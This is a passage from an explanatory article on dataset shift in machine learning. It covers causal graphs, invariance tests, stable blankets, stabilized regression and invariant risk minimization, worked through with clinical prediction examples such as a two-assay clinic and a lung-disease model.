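# Which Stable Information Should a Predictor Use When Data Change? Invariance, Causal Mechanisms and Worst-Case Risk

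## What is dataset shift, and what can stay the same when data change?

A predictor is a rule that uses the recorded facts about a case, called the covariates and written X, to guess a fact not yet recorded, called the target and written Y. For example, it might take an X-ray image and return the probability of a tumour. Machine learning finds such rules in past cases, and the usual theory assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution. Dataset shift occurs when this assumption fails and the joint distribution of X and Y where people use the predictor differs from the one in its training data. Hospitals treat different patients, laboratories replace their machines, and diseases spread or recede, so dataset shift will almost certainly affect a predictor that stays in use for some years.

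Some things stay the same when data change. A second hospital may have older patients, but their physiology will be similar. Methods based on invariance or causal models try to separate the information that stays reliable from the information that does not. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that even when this separation succeeds, using all the reliable information is not always the best way to keep the largest error small. Explaining why requires an exact meaning for "reliable", which causal models supply.

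### Covariate, label and concept shift

For years, researchers used many names for the same problem, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, recommended "dataset shift" for every case where the training and test distributions of (X, Y) differ. They classified these cases by whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

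In some problems the covariates cause the target. In card fraud, for example, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. The joint distribution then splits naturally into P(Y | X) P(X). Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. It can still harm predictions, because a model that is too simple may fit the relation between X and Y only in the region where it had plenty of training cases. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, trained models to predict which participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, were smokers. Predictions for older people got worse when the models were trained on younger people. A flexible model beat a linear one with or without the shift, which is evidence against the common hope that simple models cope better with shift.

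In other problems the target causes the covariates, as a disease causes its symptoms, and it is natural to factor the joint distribution as P(X | Y) P(Y). Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, a patient with the symptom is sick with probability 0.8. If only a fifth are sick, the probability is 0.5. A predictor trained on the first group would still predict 0.8 in the second, even though the disease causes the symptom at the same rate in both.

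Concept shift is a change in the relation between X and Y. Depending on the direction of causation, either P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same, or P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. COVID-19 caused something close to this at one US hospital, where it altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. According to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to retire the algorithm. Fevers presumably became more common too, so P(X) also changed and this was not pure concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both the relation and the other distribution change as "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

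That verdict depends on how finely the joint distribution is factored. If two factors change, nothing stays the same when there are only two, but eight stay the same when there are ten. A finer factorization requires some knowledge of what causes what, though even the two-factor scheme relies on such knowledge. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) points out that covariate shift is itself an untestable assumption with causal content. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) had already examined how causal direction affects covariate shift, concept drift and transfer between tasks.

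### Why a held-out test set does not reveal the problem

The standard way to test a predictor is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure the error on the part set aside. This detects overfitting, where a model memorises chance features of its training cases, but it cannot detect dataset shift. As Dockès and colleagues explain, a random split gives two samples from the same distribution, so any peculiarity of the data source is present in both. Collecting more data from that source reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

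*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) recounts a well-known case in which a model trained on hospitalised pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. They were less likely to die because the hospital tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The same pattern would have appeared in held-out patients from that hospital, because the same admission policy applied to them. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and it would have rated asthmatic patients as low risk before they had received the care that lowered their risk.

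An external dataset, collected by other people elsewhere, is a better test, though Dockès and colleagues warn that it may share the same bias. For example, very ill patients may be hard to recruit everywhere. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review in which 81% of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology lost accuracy on external data.

These tests rarely show why performance drops. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that a system's F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.653 when it moved from the training setting to a clinical site. (F1 combines the share of flagged images that are abnormal with the share of abnormal images that the system flags.) Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set and 27.9% of the cases at the site. That difference alone would lower F1, because false alarms make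 up a larger share of flagged images when abnormal images are rarer. The scanners and the mix of diseases may also have differed, and the radiologists who supplied the reference readings had clinical information that the system lacked. A single score is not enough to identify which part of the process changed; that requires a model of the process.

### Causal graphs, d-separation and the do-operator

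A structural causal model gives every variable an assignment that produces its value from its direct causes and some noise. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, with V_i for any variable, covariate or target:

V_i := f_i(PA(V_i), U_i)

PA(V_i) stands for the direct causes of V_i, and the noise term U_i for everything the model leaves unexplained. The noise terms are usually assumed to be independent, meaning that no hidden variable influences two recorded variables.

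The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone has pressed it, 0 if not), and the flame cooks any meat on the grill. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a directed graph, which is acyclic if no route along the arrows returns to its starting point. The gas level is a parent of the flame, which is its child, and the cooked meat is a descendant of the gas level because it lies further along the arrows.

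A path is any route through the graph, whichever way the arrows point. Three arrangements on a path matter:

- In a chain, gas level → flame → cooked meat, the ends are related, but once the flame is known the gas level adds nothing about the meat.
- In a fork, chocolate consumption ← wealth → Nobel prizes, the two ends rise and fall together although neither causes the other. Knowing the wealth of a country removes the relation.
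- In a collider, gas level → flame ← igniter, two arrows meet head to head. The ends are unrelated until one learns about the middle. If the gas is on and there is no flame, nobody has pressed the igniter.

The collider differs from the chain and the fork because learning the middle variable's value can make two independent variables dependent. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a tutorial adapted from a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, combines the three cases into a general rule. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in any distribution the model can generate.

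The reverse inference, from independence in the data to separation in the graph, requires a further assumption called faithfulness. Faithfulness fails when the effects along two paths cancel exactly, as when a drug raises blood pressure directly and lowers it by the same amount through a side effect. Even with faithfulness, data from a single environment may not determine the directions of the arrows. A chain and a fork imply the same independences, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note, while a collider implies different ones.

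The do-operator describes what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. In the model, do(V = v) replaces the assignment for V with the constant v. In the graph, it deletes every arrow into V and leaves the other arrows in place. For example, if someone lights a grill with kerosene and a match, the flame still cooks the meat, but it is no longer evidence that anyone touched the igniter.

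The difference from ordinary conditioning shows up in a formula. Let A be the severity of an illness, B a drug and C recovery, with arrows A → B, A → C and B → C. Then

P(c | b) = Σ_a P(a | b) P(c | a, b)

P(c | do(b)) = Σ_a P(a) P(c | a, b)

Suppose half of all patients are severe cases, and with the drug 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones recover. Doctors give the drug to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Severe cases then make up 90% of the patients who took the drug, so the recovery rate among those patients is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44. If everyone had to take it, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. The two calculations differ only in the weights they give to severe and mild cases. The weights in the first depend on the doctors' prescribing habits, so the 0.44 would change if those habits changed, but the 0.60 would not.

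### Stable and mutable mechanisms

The joint distribution of all the variables in a causal graph is a product with one factor per variable:

P(V_1, …, V_n) = P(V_1 | PA(V_1)) × … × P(V_n | PA(V_n))

Each factor is a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. Most of the many other ways to factorise a distribution are useless for transfer. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature. P(altitude) differs because the two countries have different altitudes, but P(temperature | altitude) should be nearly the same in both because it reflects the physics of the atmosphere. If we instead factorise into P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature), both factors generally differ between the countries, even though the only underlying difference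 is in altitude.

The example rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism in a system does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. The idea is older than machine learning. Schölkopf and colleagues trace it to the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed that changing one structural equation leaves the others intact. Variables can still be strongly related when their mechanisms are independent, as altitude and temperature are.

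The principle allows any number of mechanisms to change together, but under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, proposed by Schölkopf and colleagues, a small change in the distribution usually changes only a few factors of the causal factorisation. According to *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), this means that only the affected parts of a causal model need adapting after a shift, whereas a non-causal model may need retraining from end to end.

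This is a hypothesis about the world, and a hedged one. It seems plausible when a laboratory changes one machine. It is less so for a move between two countries' health systems, where patients, scanners, coding habits and treatment rules may all differ at once. Whether a mechanism looks stable also depends on what has been recorded. In the pneumonia case the biology was the same everywhere, but nobody had given the model the intensive-care variable. What it could learn was

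P(death | pneumonia, asthma) = Σ_i P(death | pneumonia, asthma, i) P(i | asthma)

where i is whether the patient went to intensive care. The last factor is hospital policy, so the whole expression changes with policy. Subbaswamy and colleagues observe that with intensive care on record, P(death | pneumonia, asthma, intensive care) would have been stable.

An environment, written e, is a setting such as a hospital or an age group with its own joint distribution P^e(X, Y). Liu and colleagues assume that all environments share one graph and that their distributions have the form

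P^e(X, Y) = P(Y | PA(Y)) × ∏ P(X_i | PA(X_i)) × ∏ P^e(X_j | PA(X_j))

The first product runs over the stable set, S, which contains every covariate whose mechanism is the same in all environments. The second runs over the mutable variables, M, whose mechanisms may change, so only these factors carry the superscript e. To tell stable from mutable variables using data, Liu and colleagues also need every mutable mechanism to differ between at least two training environments. Otherwise, a mechanism that could change but didn't do so in training would look stable.

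The first factor implicitly relies on the strong assumption that the mechanism of Y never changes. If Y has no parents in the graph, this means P(Y) is the same everywhere, which rules out label shift. That is false for a disease whose frequency varies between regions, so one would have to add the causes of the disease to the graph or correct for its frequency separately.

A variable is stable if it is generated the same way in every environment, given its parents. Its relation to Y can still differ between environments if one of those parents is mutable. So S need not be an invariant subset, meaning a set of covariates given which the distribution of Y is the same in every environment. The surgery predictor avoids this problem by treating the mutable variables as if someone had set them with the do-operator.

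### Average risk and worst-case risk

To compare predictors one needs a measure of error. For a predictor f in environment e, the squared-error risk is the expected squared distance between the target and the prediction:

R_e(f) = E_e[(Y − f(X))²]

Within a single environment, the best predictor under this measure is the conditional mean, E_e[Y | X = x]. When Y is 1 for sick and 0 for healthy, that mean is the probability of being sick given X = x, and f returns probabilities.

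With several environments there are several risks, and it takes a decision to turn them into one number. The average risk gives each environment a weight w_e, with the weights summing to 1:

R_avg(f) = Σ_e w_e R_e(f)

The worst-case risk takes the largest over ℰ, the set of all environments considered possible:

R_max(f) = max over e in ℰ of R_e(f)

Average risk and worst-case risk can rank predictors differently. Suppose one predictor has risks of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20 in three hospitals, and another has 0.12 in each. With the hospitals weighted equally, the first has the lower average risk, 0.10 against 0.12, but the second has the lower worst-case risk, 0.12 against 0.20. A minimax predictor is one with the lowest worst-case risk in a given class. Liu and colleagues look for one among stable predictors only, and take the worst case over environments that may be missing from the training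 data.

The worst-case criterion therefore offers a guarantee even for environments nobody has measured, but the guarantee is only as sensible as the choice of ℰ. If ℰ includes absurd environments, the minimax predictor will be chosen to limit the risk in them, and it may predict worse everywhere else.

### A clinic with two assays

To illustrate these definitions, suppose clinics want to predict a disease, Y, that affects one patient in ten. Each patient gets one of two laboratory tests, assay 1 or assay 0. The covariate X_M records which test the patient got, and the covariate X_1 records the result, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The numbers are illustrative, but Liu and colleagues studied the worst case for this example's graph.

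Assay 1 is a good test, positive in every sick patient and in one in nine healthy patients. Assay 0 is uninformative because it is positive with probability one half whether or not the patient is sick.

| Probability of a positive result (X_1 = 1) | Sick (Y = 1) | Healthy (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Assay 1 (X_M = 1) | 1 | 1/9 |
| Assay 0 (X_M = 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The chemistry of the assays is the same in every clinic, so this table holds everywhere and X_1 is a stable variable. Staff do not know Y when they choose an assay, but they see symptoms caused by the disease, so their choice depends on Y. How it depends on Y is a matter of local policy, so X_M is mutable. One clinic may keep assay 1 for patients who look ill, and another may use whichever assay is in stock. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists testing protocols among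 the causes of drift, both over time and between settings. In a given clinic, q_1 is the share of sick patients who get assay 1, and q_0 is the share of healthy patients who do.

| Variable | Parents | Mechanism | Across clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, disease | none | P(Y = 1) = 0.1 | the same |
| X_M, choice of assay | Y | assay 1 with probability q_1 if sick, q_0 if healthy | may change |
| X_1, result | Y and X_M | the table of positive results above | the same |

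The graph has three arrows: Y → X_M, Y → X_1 and X_M → X_1. The disease influences the result directly and also through the choice of assay, and X_1 is a collider on the path Y → X_1 ← X_M. Setting the assay from outside, with do(X_M = 1), would delete the first arrow and leave the other two. The joint distribution in clinic e is

P^e(Y, X_M, X_1) = P(Y) × P^e(X_M | Y) × P(X_1 | X_M, Y)

In a clinic that gives assay 1 to 80% of its sick patients, the probability that a patient is sick, gets assay 1 and tests positive is 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08. In a clinic that gives it to 20% of its sick patients, only the middle factor changes, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02.

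The set ℰ contains every possible policy, so q_1 and q_0 can each take any value from 0 to 1. The whole stable set is S = {X_1}, so a predictor restricted to subsets of S can use either the test result or no features.

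## How do invariance tests choose which variables to use?

The clinic example included a causal graph and a list of the mechanisms that may change. Researchers often have only data from several environments. With invariance tests, they can look for sets of covariates for which the conditional distribution of Y is the same across these environments.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this idea to find causes. Suppose the environments differ in any way at all except in the mechanism of Y. Then the distribution of Y given all its direct causes, PA(Y), is the same in every environment. In the linear case,

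Y^e = μ + X^e γ + ε^e

The coefficients γ are zero for every covariate that is not a direct cause of Y, that is, not in PA(Y). The noise ε^e is independent of the direct causes and has the same distribution in every environment e, while the covariates X^e may have any distribution. So if the distribution of Y given a set of covariates changes between environments, that set is not PA(Y).

Their method, invariant causal prediction, applies this reasoning to every candidate set:

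1. For each subset of the covariates, including the empty one, test whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments, at a chosen significance level α.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the covariates that belong to all the subsets kept.

The clinic example has four subsets to test. Suppose clinic A gives assay 1 to 80% of its sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones, and clinic B reverses these percentages.

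| Subset | Probability of disease given | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| {X_1} | a positive result | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| {X_M} | assay 1 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| {X_M, X_1} | a positive result on assay 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With enough patients, the test rejects every subset except the empty one, so the method returns no covariates. This is correct because neither recorded covariate causes the disease. The result X_1 is a stable variable, but {X_1} fails the test because the two clinics use the assays differently.

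For linear models, Peters and colleagues propose two tests. One fits a regression to all environments but one, checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than noise can explain, and repeats this for each environment. The other is faster. It fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals (the differences between Y and the predictions) across environments. In data from yeast, for example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in samples where experimenters had knocked out other genes than in ordinary samples, so the empty set of predictors failed. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the set containing only that gene passed.

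The method comes with a guarantee. If Ĉ is the set it returns, then

P(Ĉ ⊆ PA(Y)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because Ĉ is the intersection of the subsets kept. If PA(Y) is one of them, Ĉ can contain only direct causes, and a valid test rejects PA(Y) by mistake with probability at most α. The number of subsets tested doesn't affect this bound, because only the test of PA(Y) has to be correct. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which variables the environments changed, but it requires that no environment changes the mechanism of Y and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

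This limits false discoveries and promises nothing about finding the true causes. A method that always returned the empty set would satisfy it too. In practice invariant causal prediction often returns few variables or none, for several reasons:

- The environments may be too similar. If they are identical, the empty set passes, and the intersection is then empty whatever else passes.
- Different subsets may carry the same stable information. In a chain X_1 → X_2 → Y where only the distribution of X_1 changes, {X_1} and {X_2} both pass, and they have no member in common.
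- The samples may be small. A weak test fails to reject wrong subsets, and each extra subset can only shrink the intersection.

Adding an environment can enlarge the set of causes that the method can identify, and never shrinks it. Merging environments gives larger samples but can shrink this set, and Peters and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between identifying causes and statistical power.

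### The most predictive invariant subset

Caution of this kind suits a scientist who wants to know what causes Y. It suits prediction much less well. If all environments are identical, there is no reason to leave out any covariate, yet invariant causal prediction leaves out all of them. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, therefore kept the test and dropped the intersection. For each subset, their algorithm regresses Y on the covariates in it and tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every training environment. Among the subsets whose p-value exceeds a threshold δ, it picks the one with the smallest error on validation data. That subset may well contain effects of Y. (With d covariates there are 2^d subsets, so a full search is feasible only when d is small or after some screening.)

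The change reverses the effect of a weak test. In invariant causal prediction, a subset that passes by mistake can only remove variables from the answer, whereas the new algorithm can select that subset as its answer. It often will, because a covariate that makes a subset unstable may still predict Y very well in the training data. The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold δ. At δ = 0, every subset passes and the algorithm selects all the covariates. When δ is too high, no subset passes and the algorithm falls back on the subset with the largest p-value.

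Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use a simple model to examine whether predicting from only an invariant subset of the covariates is worth the lost information, first in terms of average error over new environments. In the model, a cause X_1 determines Y up to noise with variance σ², and Y has an effect X_2 = γY + noise, where γ is drawn afresh for each environment. A predictor that uses only X_1 has error σ² in every environment. If γ has mean zero, a regression on both covariates, fitted to the pooled training data, has an expected error of at least σ² in a new environment. If γ has a nonzero mean, the regression on both can do better, unless γ varies a lot. So on average, an effect of Y can still be worth using if its strength changes only a little between environments.

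Their worst-case result is more general. Take an invariant subset T, let f_T(x) = E[Y | X_T = x_T], and let 𝒬_T be the family of all joint distributions of X and Y in which Y given X_T is distributed as in training. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem states that f_T is a minimax predictor for this family:

max over Q in 𝒬_T of E_Q[(Y − f_T(X))²] ≤ max over Q in 𝒬_T of E_Q[(Y − f(X))²] for every f

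To prove it, take any distribution Q in the family and build a second one, Q', that keeps the joint distribution of X_T and Y but draws all the other covariates independently of them. Q' is still in the family, since the distribution of Y given X_T has not changed. The other covariates don't help predict Y under Q', so no predictor f has a lower error there than f_T. And f_T has the same error under Q' as under Q, because its error depends only on X_T and Y. So the error of f under Q' is at least the error of f_T under Q. Since this holds for every Q in the family, the largest error of f over the family is at least the largest error of f_T.

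However, the family depends on T. Suppose X_1 causes Y, and X_2 is an effect of Y whose mechanism never changes. Both {X_1} and {X_1, X_2} are invariant, and the theorem holds for both. The family for {X_1} includes distributions in which X_2 is unrelated to Y. Ignoring X_2 is optimal over this family because of those distributions, but they never occur if X_2's mechanism never changes. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) extend the theorem to classification in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. They point out that each invariant subset is optimal against its own family of shifts, so the theorem does not determine which subset to use.

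### The stable blanket

A causal graph gives a better answer. With only one environment, the variables to use are the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of covariates that makes the others uninformative about Y. In a graph without loops or hidden variables, it consists of Y's parents, its children, and the children's other parents. With several environments, some of the children may be mutable, and conditioning on a mutable child or one of its descendants makes Y depend on the environment. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the stable blanket, which is the Markov blanket of Y after mutable children and their descendants are deleted from the graph.

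In symbols, let CH and DE stand for children and descendants, let CH_mut(Y) be the mutable children of Y, and let a backslash mean "without". The variables to delete are

F(Y) = CH_mut(Y) ∪ DE(CH_mut(Y))

and the stable blanket is

SB(Y) = PA(Y) ∪ (CH(Y) \ F(Y)) ∪ (PA(CH(Y) \ F(Y)) \ {Y})

As an example, suppose hospitals want to estimate the severity of a lung disease, Y, from five covariates.

| Variable | Mechanism | Across hospitals |
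|---|---|---|
| X_1, exposure to dust at work | noise | may change |
| Y, severity | X_1 + noise | the same |
| X_3, a genetic score | noise | the same |
| X_2, a blood marker | Y + X_3 + noise | the same |
| X_4, dose of a drug | cY + noise | may change |
| X_5, a side effect | X_4 + noise | the same |

The noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The number c measures how strongly doctors in a given hospital adjust the dose to severity.

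The only parent of Y is X_1. The children of Y are X_2 and X_4, of which only X_4 is mutable, so F(Y) = {X_4, X_5}. The remaining child is X_2, whose other parent is X_3. The stable blanket is therefore {X_1, X_2, X_3}. It includes X_1 even though exposure varies between regions, because a change in a cause of Y does not change the distribution of Y given that cause. It excludes X_5 even though the drug has the same side effects everywhere, because X_5 carries information about the dose. The stable blanket thus differs from the stable set, which here is {X_2, X_3, X_5}.

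The following table gives the expected squared error for several choices of covariates. All the predictors were fitted in a hospital where the dose depends on severity (c = 1), and the last column gives their error in a hospital where it does not (c = 0).

| Covariates used | Invariant subset? | Error, c = 1 | Error, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X_1, X_2 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
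| X_1, X_2, X_3 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4 | no | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The genetic score X_3 is unrelated to severity by itself, but including it lowers the error from 0.67 to 0.50 because it explains part of the blood marker. With enough data from hospitals that differ in both exposure and dosing, invariant causal prediction would return {X_1}, the only covariate in every invariant subset. That is the correct set of causes, but predicting from it gives twice the error of predicting from the stable blanket.

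Pfister and colleagues proved that the stable blanket has the lowest average error among invariant subsets. Lemma 2 of Kühne and colleagues strengthens this. For every predictor f that does not use the variables in F(Y), and for every environment e,

R_e(f) ≥ R_e(f_SB)

where f_SB is the expected value of Y given the stable blanket. In particular, the stable blanket is at least as good as the causal parents in every single environment, and not just on average or in the worst one.

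The proof has two steps. First, the stable blanket d-separates Y from all other covariates outside F(Y), so given the blanket, those covariates add no information about Y. This makes f_SB the conditional mean of Y given all covariates outside F(Y), and no predictor with the same information can do better. Second, the blanket d-separates Y from the environment, so f_SB is the same function in every environment and can be learned from the training environments.

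The size of the stable blanket depends on what can change. It is the whole Markov blanket if no mechanism is mutable, and only the parents of Y if every covariate is mutable. In the clinic example it is empty, because the choice of assay is a mutable child of the disease and the test result is a descendant of that choice. The predictor therefore assigns every patient a probability of 0.1 and makes no use of a good assay. This is consistent with Lemma 2, which does not cover predictors that use F(Y). Kühne and colleagues show that the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors only under further conditions.

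### Stabilized regression

Without a graph, one has to estimate the stable blanket from data. Under faithfulness, no subset that is invariant across all possible environments contains a variable from F(Y). The stable blanket is therefore a most predictive invariant subset, and the search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues is one way to look for it. But that search relies on a single subset, and one mistaken test can change which subset it selects.

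Stabilized regression, the method of Pfister and colleagues, averages over several subsets instead:

f_SR(x) = Σ_T w_T f_T(x)

The method computes two scores for each subset T of the variables. The stability score measures how well the regression on T agrees across environments, and the prediction score measures how small its error is. A subset gets zero weight if its stability score falls below a cut-off, or if it passes but predicts clearly worse than the best subset that passes. The remaining subsets share the weight equally. The method sets the prediction cut-off by resampling the data many times, recomputing the best subset's prediction score each time, and taking a chosen quantile of those scores. Kühne and colleagues adapted the procedure to classification by replacing the regressions, the tests and the error measure with their counterparts for a yes-or-no target.

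Averaging helps when several subsets are nearly tied and chance would otherwise decide between them. It helps less when an unstable subset passes the stability test and predicts much better than the others. The second cut-off then removes the stable subsets and leaves only the unstable one in the average.

One might ask whether such machinery is necessary, since an ordinary regression on pooled data from varied environments already learns to put less weight on unstable covariates. Pfister and colleagues work this out for a linear model in which X_1 causes Y, and X_2 is Y plus a shift I that differs between environments, plus noise. With all noise variances equal to 1, the pooled regression gives X_2 the coefficient

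1 / (2 + Var(I))

The coefficient is 0.5 when I does not vary and 0.1 when I has a variance of 8. It approaches zero only as the variance grows without bound. Even a coefficient of 0.1 moves every prediction by 2 in a new environment with I = 20, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise in Y. Pooling is therefore adequate if the training environments vary at least as much as the new ones will. Explicit tests for stability are most useful when the new environments will vary more.

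### Why invariance in training may not carry over

All these methods can check invariance only across the environments they have data from. Applying the result to a new environment requires assuming that the invariance holds there too, so Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state this assumption separately. They call it strong, note that no training data can test it, and doubt that anything nontrivial can be said about unseen environments without an assumption of this type.

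An invariance test fails most obviously when a mechanism that can change did not change during training. Suppose all the training hospitals in the lung example follow the same dosing guideline. Then {X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4} passes the test, and a search for the most predictive subset will choose it because it has the smallest error, 0.33. In a hospital that ignores severity when setting the dose, the error rises to 0.78. More patients from the same training hospitals would not help. In simulations, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found that their algorithm selected non-causal covariates in a large share of runs when nothing had acted on those covariates in training, and usually excluded them when something had.

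Pfister and colleagues give two conditions under which the training environments are sufficient: faithfulness, and that whenever Y depends on the environment given some subset, the mean of Y given that subset differs between at least two training environments. The second condition resembles Liu and colleagues' assumption that every mutable mechanism changes at least once in training. The data cannot confirm these assumptions, but knowledge of the setting may help. For example, a doctor who knows that dosing guidelines differ between countries can leave out X_4 whatever the test shows.

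Measurements from the new environment can also help, even if they don't include Y. In *Domain adaptation by using causal inference to predict invariant conditional distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2018) used such measurements to predict which conditional distributions would carry over to the new environment. Their method doesn't require a known causal graph.

Even if the distribution of Y given X_1 is the same everywhere, workers in a new region may breathe in far more dust than anyone in the training data, which then don't show what the distribution is at that level. A linear model extrapolates correctly if the relation is linear. Kühne and colleagues note that a flexible model needs some other assumption about what happens outside the range of its training data.

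### Hidden variables and feedback loops

So far, every common cause of the variables has been recorded. Suppose instead that poverty, which is unrecorded, raises both exposure to dust and the severity of the disease. One has to condition on X_1 to stop changes in exposure from affecting the prediction. But X_1 is now a collider between the environment and poverty, so conditioning on it makes Y depend on the environment through poverty. The graph therefore doesn't guarantee invariance for any subset of the recorded variables, not even the causal parents of Y among them.

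The main results of *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) assume that the environment does not act directly on Y or on any variable linked to Y through a chain of hidden common causes. This rules out the case of poverty and dust, but it ensures that invariant subsets exist. One finds them much as before, by deleting some variables with their descendants and taking the Markov blanket of Y in what is left. There may be more than one choice of what to delete, and different choices can lead to different candidates, which Xiang calls stable frontiers. The paper also covers feedback loops, such as those between price and supply, by treating all the variables on a loop as one unit. With loops but no hidden variables, the best stable set is again unique.

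Kühne and colleagues give an example in which the graph alone does not determine which stable frontier is better. Y causes X_1 with strength a, and X_2 causes X_3. One hidden variable influences X_1 and X_2, another influences Y and X_3, and the environment shifts X_2. Deleting X_2 and its descendant X_3 leaves {X_1}, while deleting X_1 leaves {X_2, X_3}. With their choice of noise, {X_1} has error 1/(1 + a²) and {X_2, X_3} has error 3/4. {X_1} is therefore much better when a = 2, with error 0.20, but slightly worse when a = 1/2, with error 0.80.

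Using all three covariates untransformed is not safe, because the distribution of Y given all three depends on the environment. But a shift in X_2 moves X_3 by the same amount, so the shift cancels in the difference X_3 − X_2. A predictor that uses only X_1 and this difference is invariant under such shifts. Its error is 3/(3a² + 4), which is 0.19 for a = 2 and 0.63 for a = 1/2, lower than the error of either subset in both cases. A method that only chooses which variables to include cannot find this predictor.

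## Can a model learn invariant features instead of selecting variables?

A feature is a quantity computed from the covariates, and it can be safe to use even when the covariates themselves are not. The difference X_3 − X_2 is a simple example. With images and text, almost all the useful information is in features. A photograph's covariates are its pixels, and the same pixel may show a cow's ear in one photograph and grass in another. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore assume that causes and effects lie among the photographed objects, not the pixels. If so, there is little point in searching for an invariant subset of pixels, and a model has to learn invariant features instead.

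Suppose pastures appear in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. A model trained on the pooled photographs may learn to associate green landscapes with cows, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. But a method that keeps the two countries' photographs separate can use the difference between 80% and 90% as evidence that the background is unstable.

### Invariant risk minimization

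Let Φ be a function that turns the covariates into features, and w a function that turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimization looks for features for which one and the same w is the best choice in every training environment:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all functions w̄, for every training environment e

For squared error, the best w is the conditional mean, so the constraint requires E_e[Y | Φ(X)] to be the same in every environment, at least for feature values that occur in all of them. This is weaker than the definition of an invariant subset, which requires the whole conditional distribution of Y to stay the same.

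The difference matters in an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, where X_1 causes Y and Y causes X_2. X_1 and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X_2 always has variance 1. A regression on both covariates gives X_2 the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X_1 alone gives X_1 the weight 1 in both environments, so Φ(X) = X_1 satisfies the constraint. Invariant causal prediction would reject {X_1} because the residual variance changes. Minimising the largest training risk also fails to find this predictor. Under regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and minimising any such average here gives X_2 a large weight.

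The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it for a given Φ means solving another minimisation problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They let Φ(X) be the prediction itself, multiply it by a number w, and measure how far w = 1 is from being the best multiplier:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

If scaling all the predictions by a common factor would lower the error in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive. For squared error, the derivative is 2E_e[(Φ(X) − Y)Φ(X)]. The penalty has weight λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the pooled data.

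*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes minimising the sum of the training risks plus a multiple of their variance, which favours predictors with similar errors in every environment. Risk extrapolation can also protect against covariate shift, but if some environments are noisier than others, it may make the predictor equally bad in all of them.

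### How many environments are enough?
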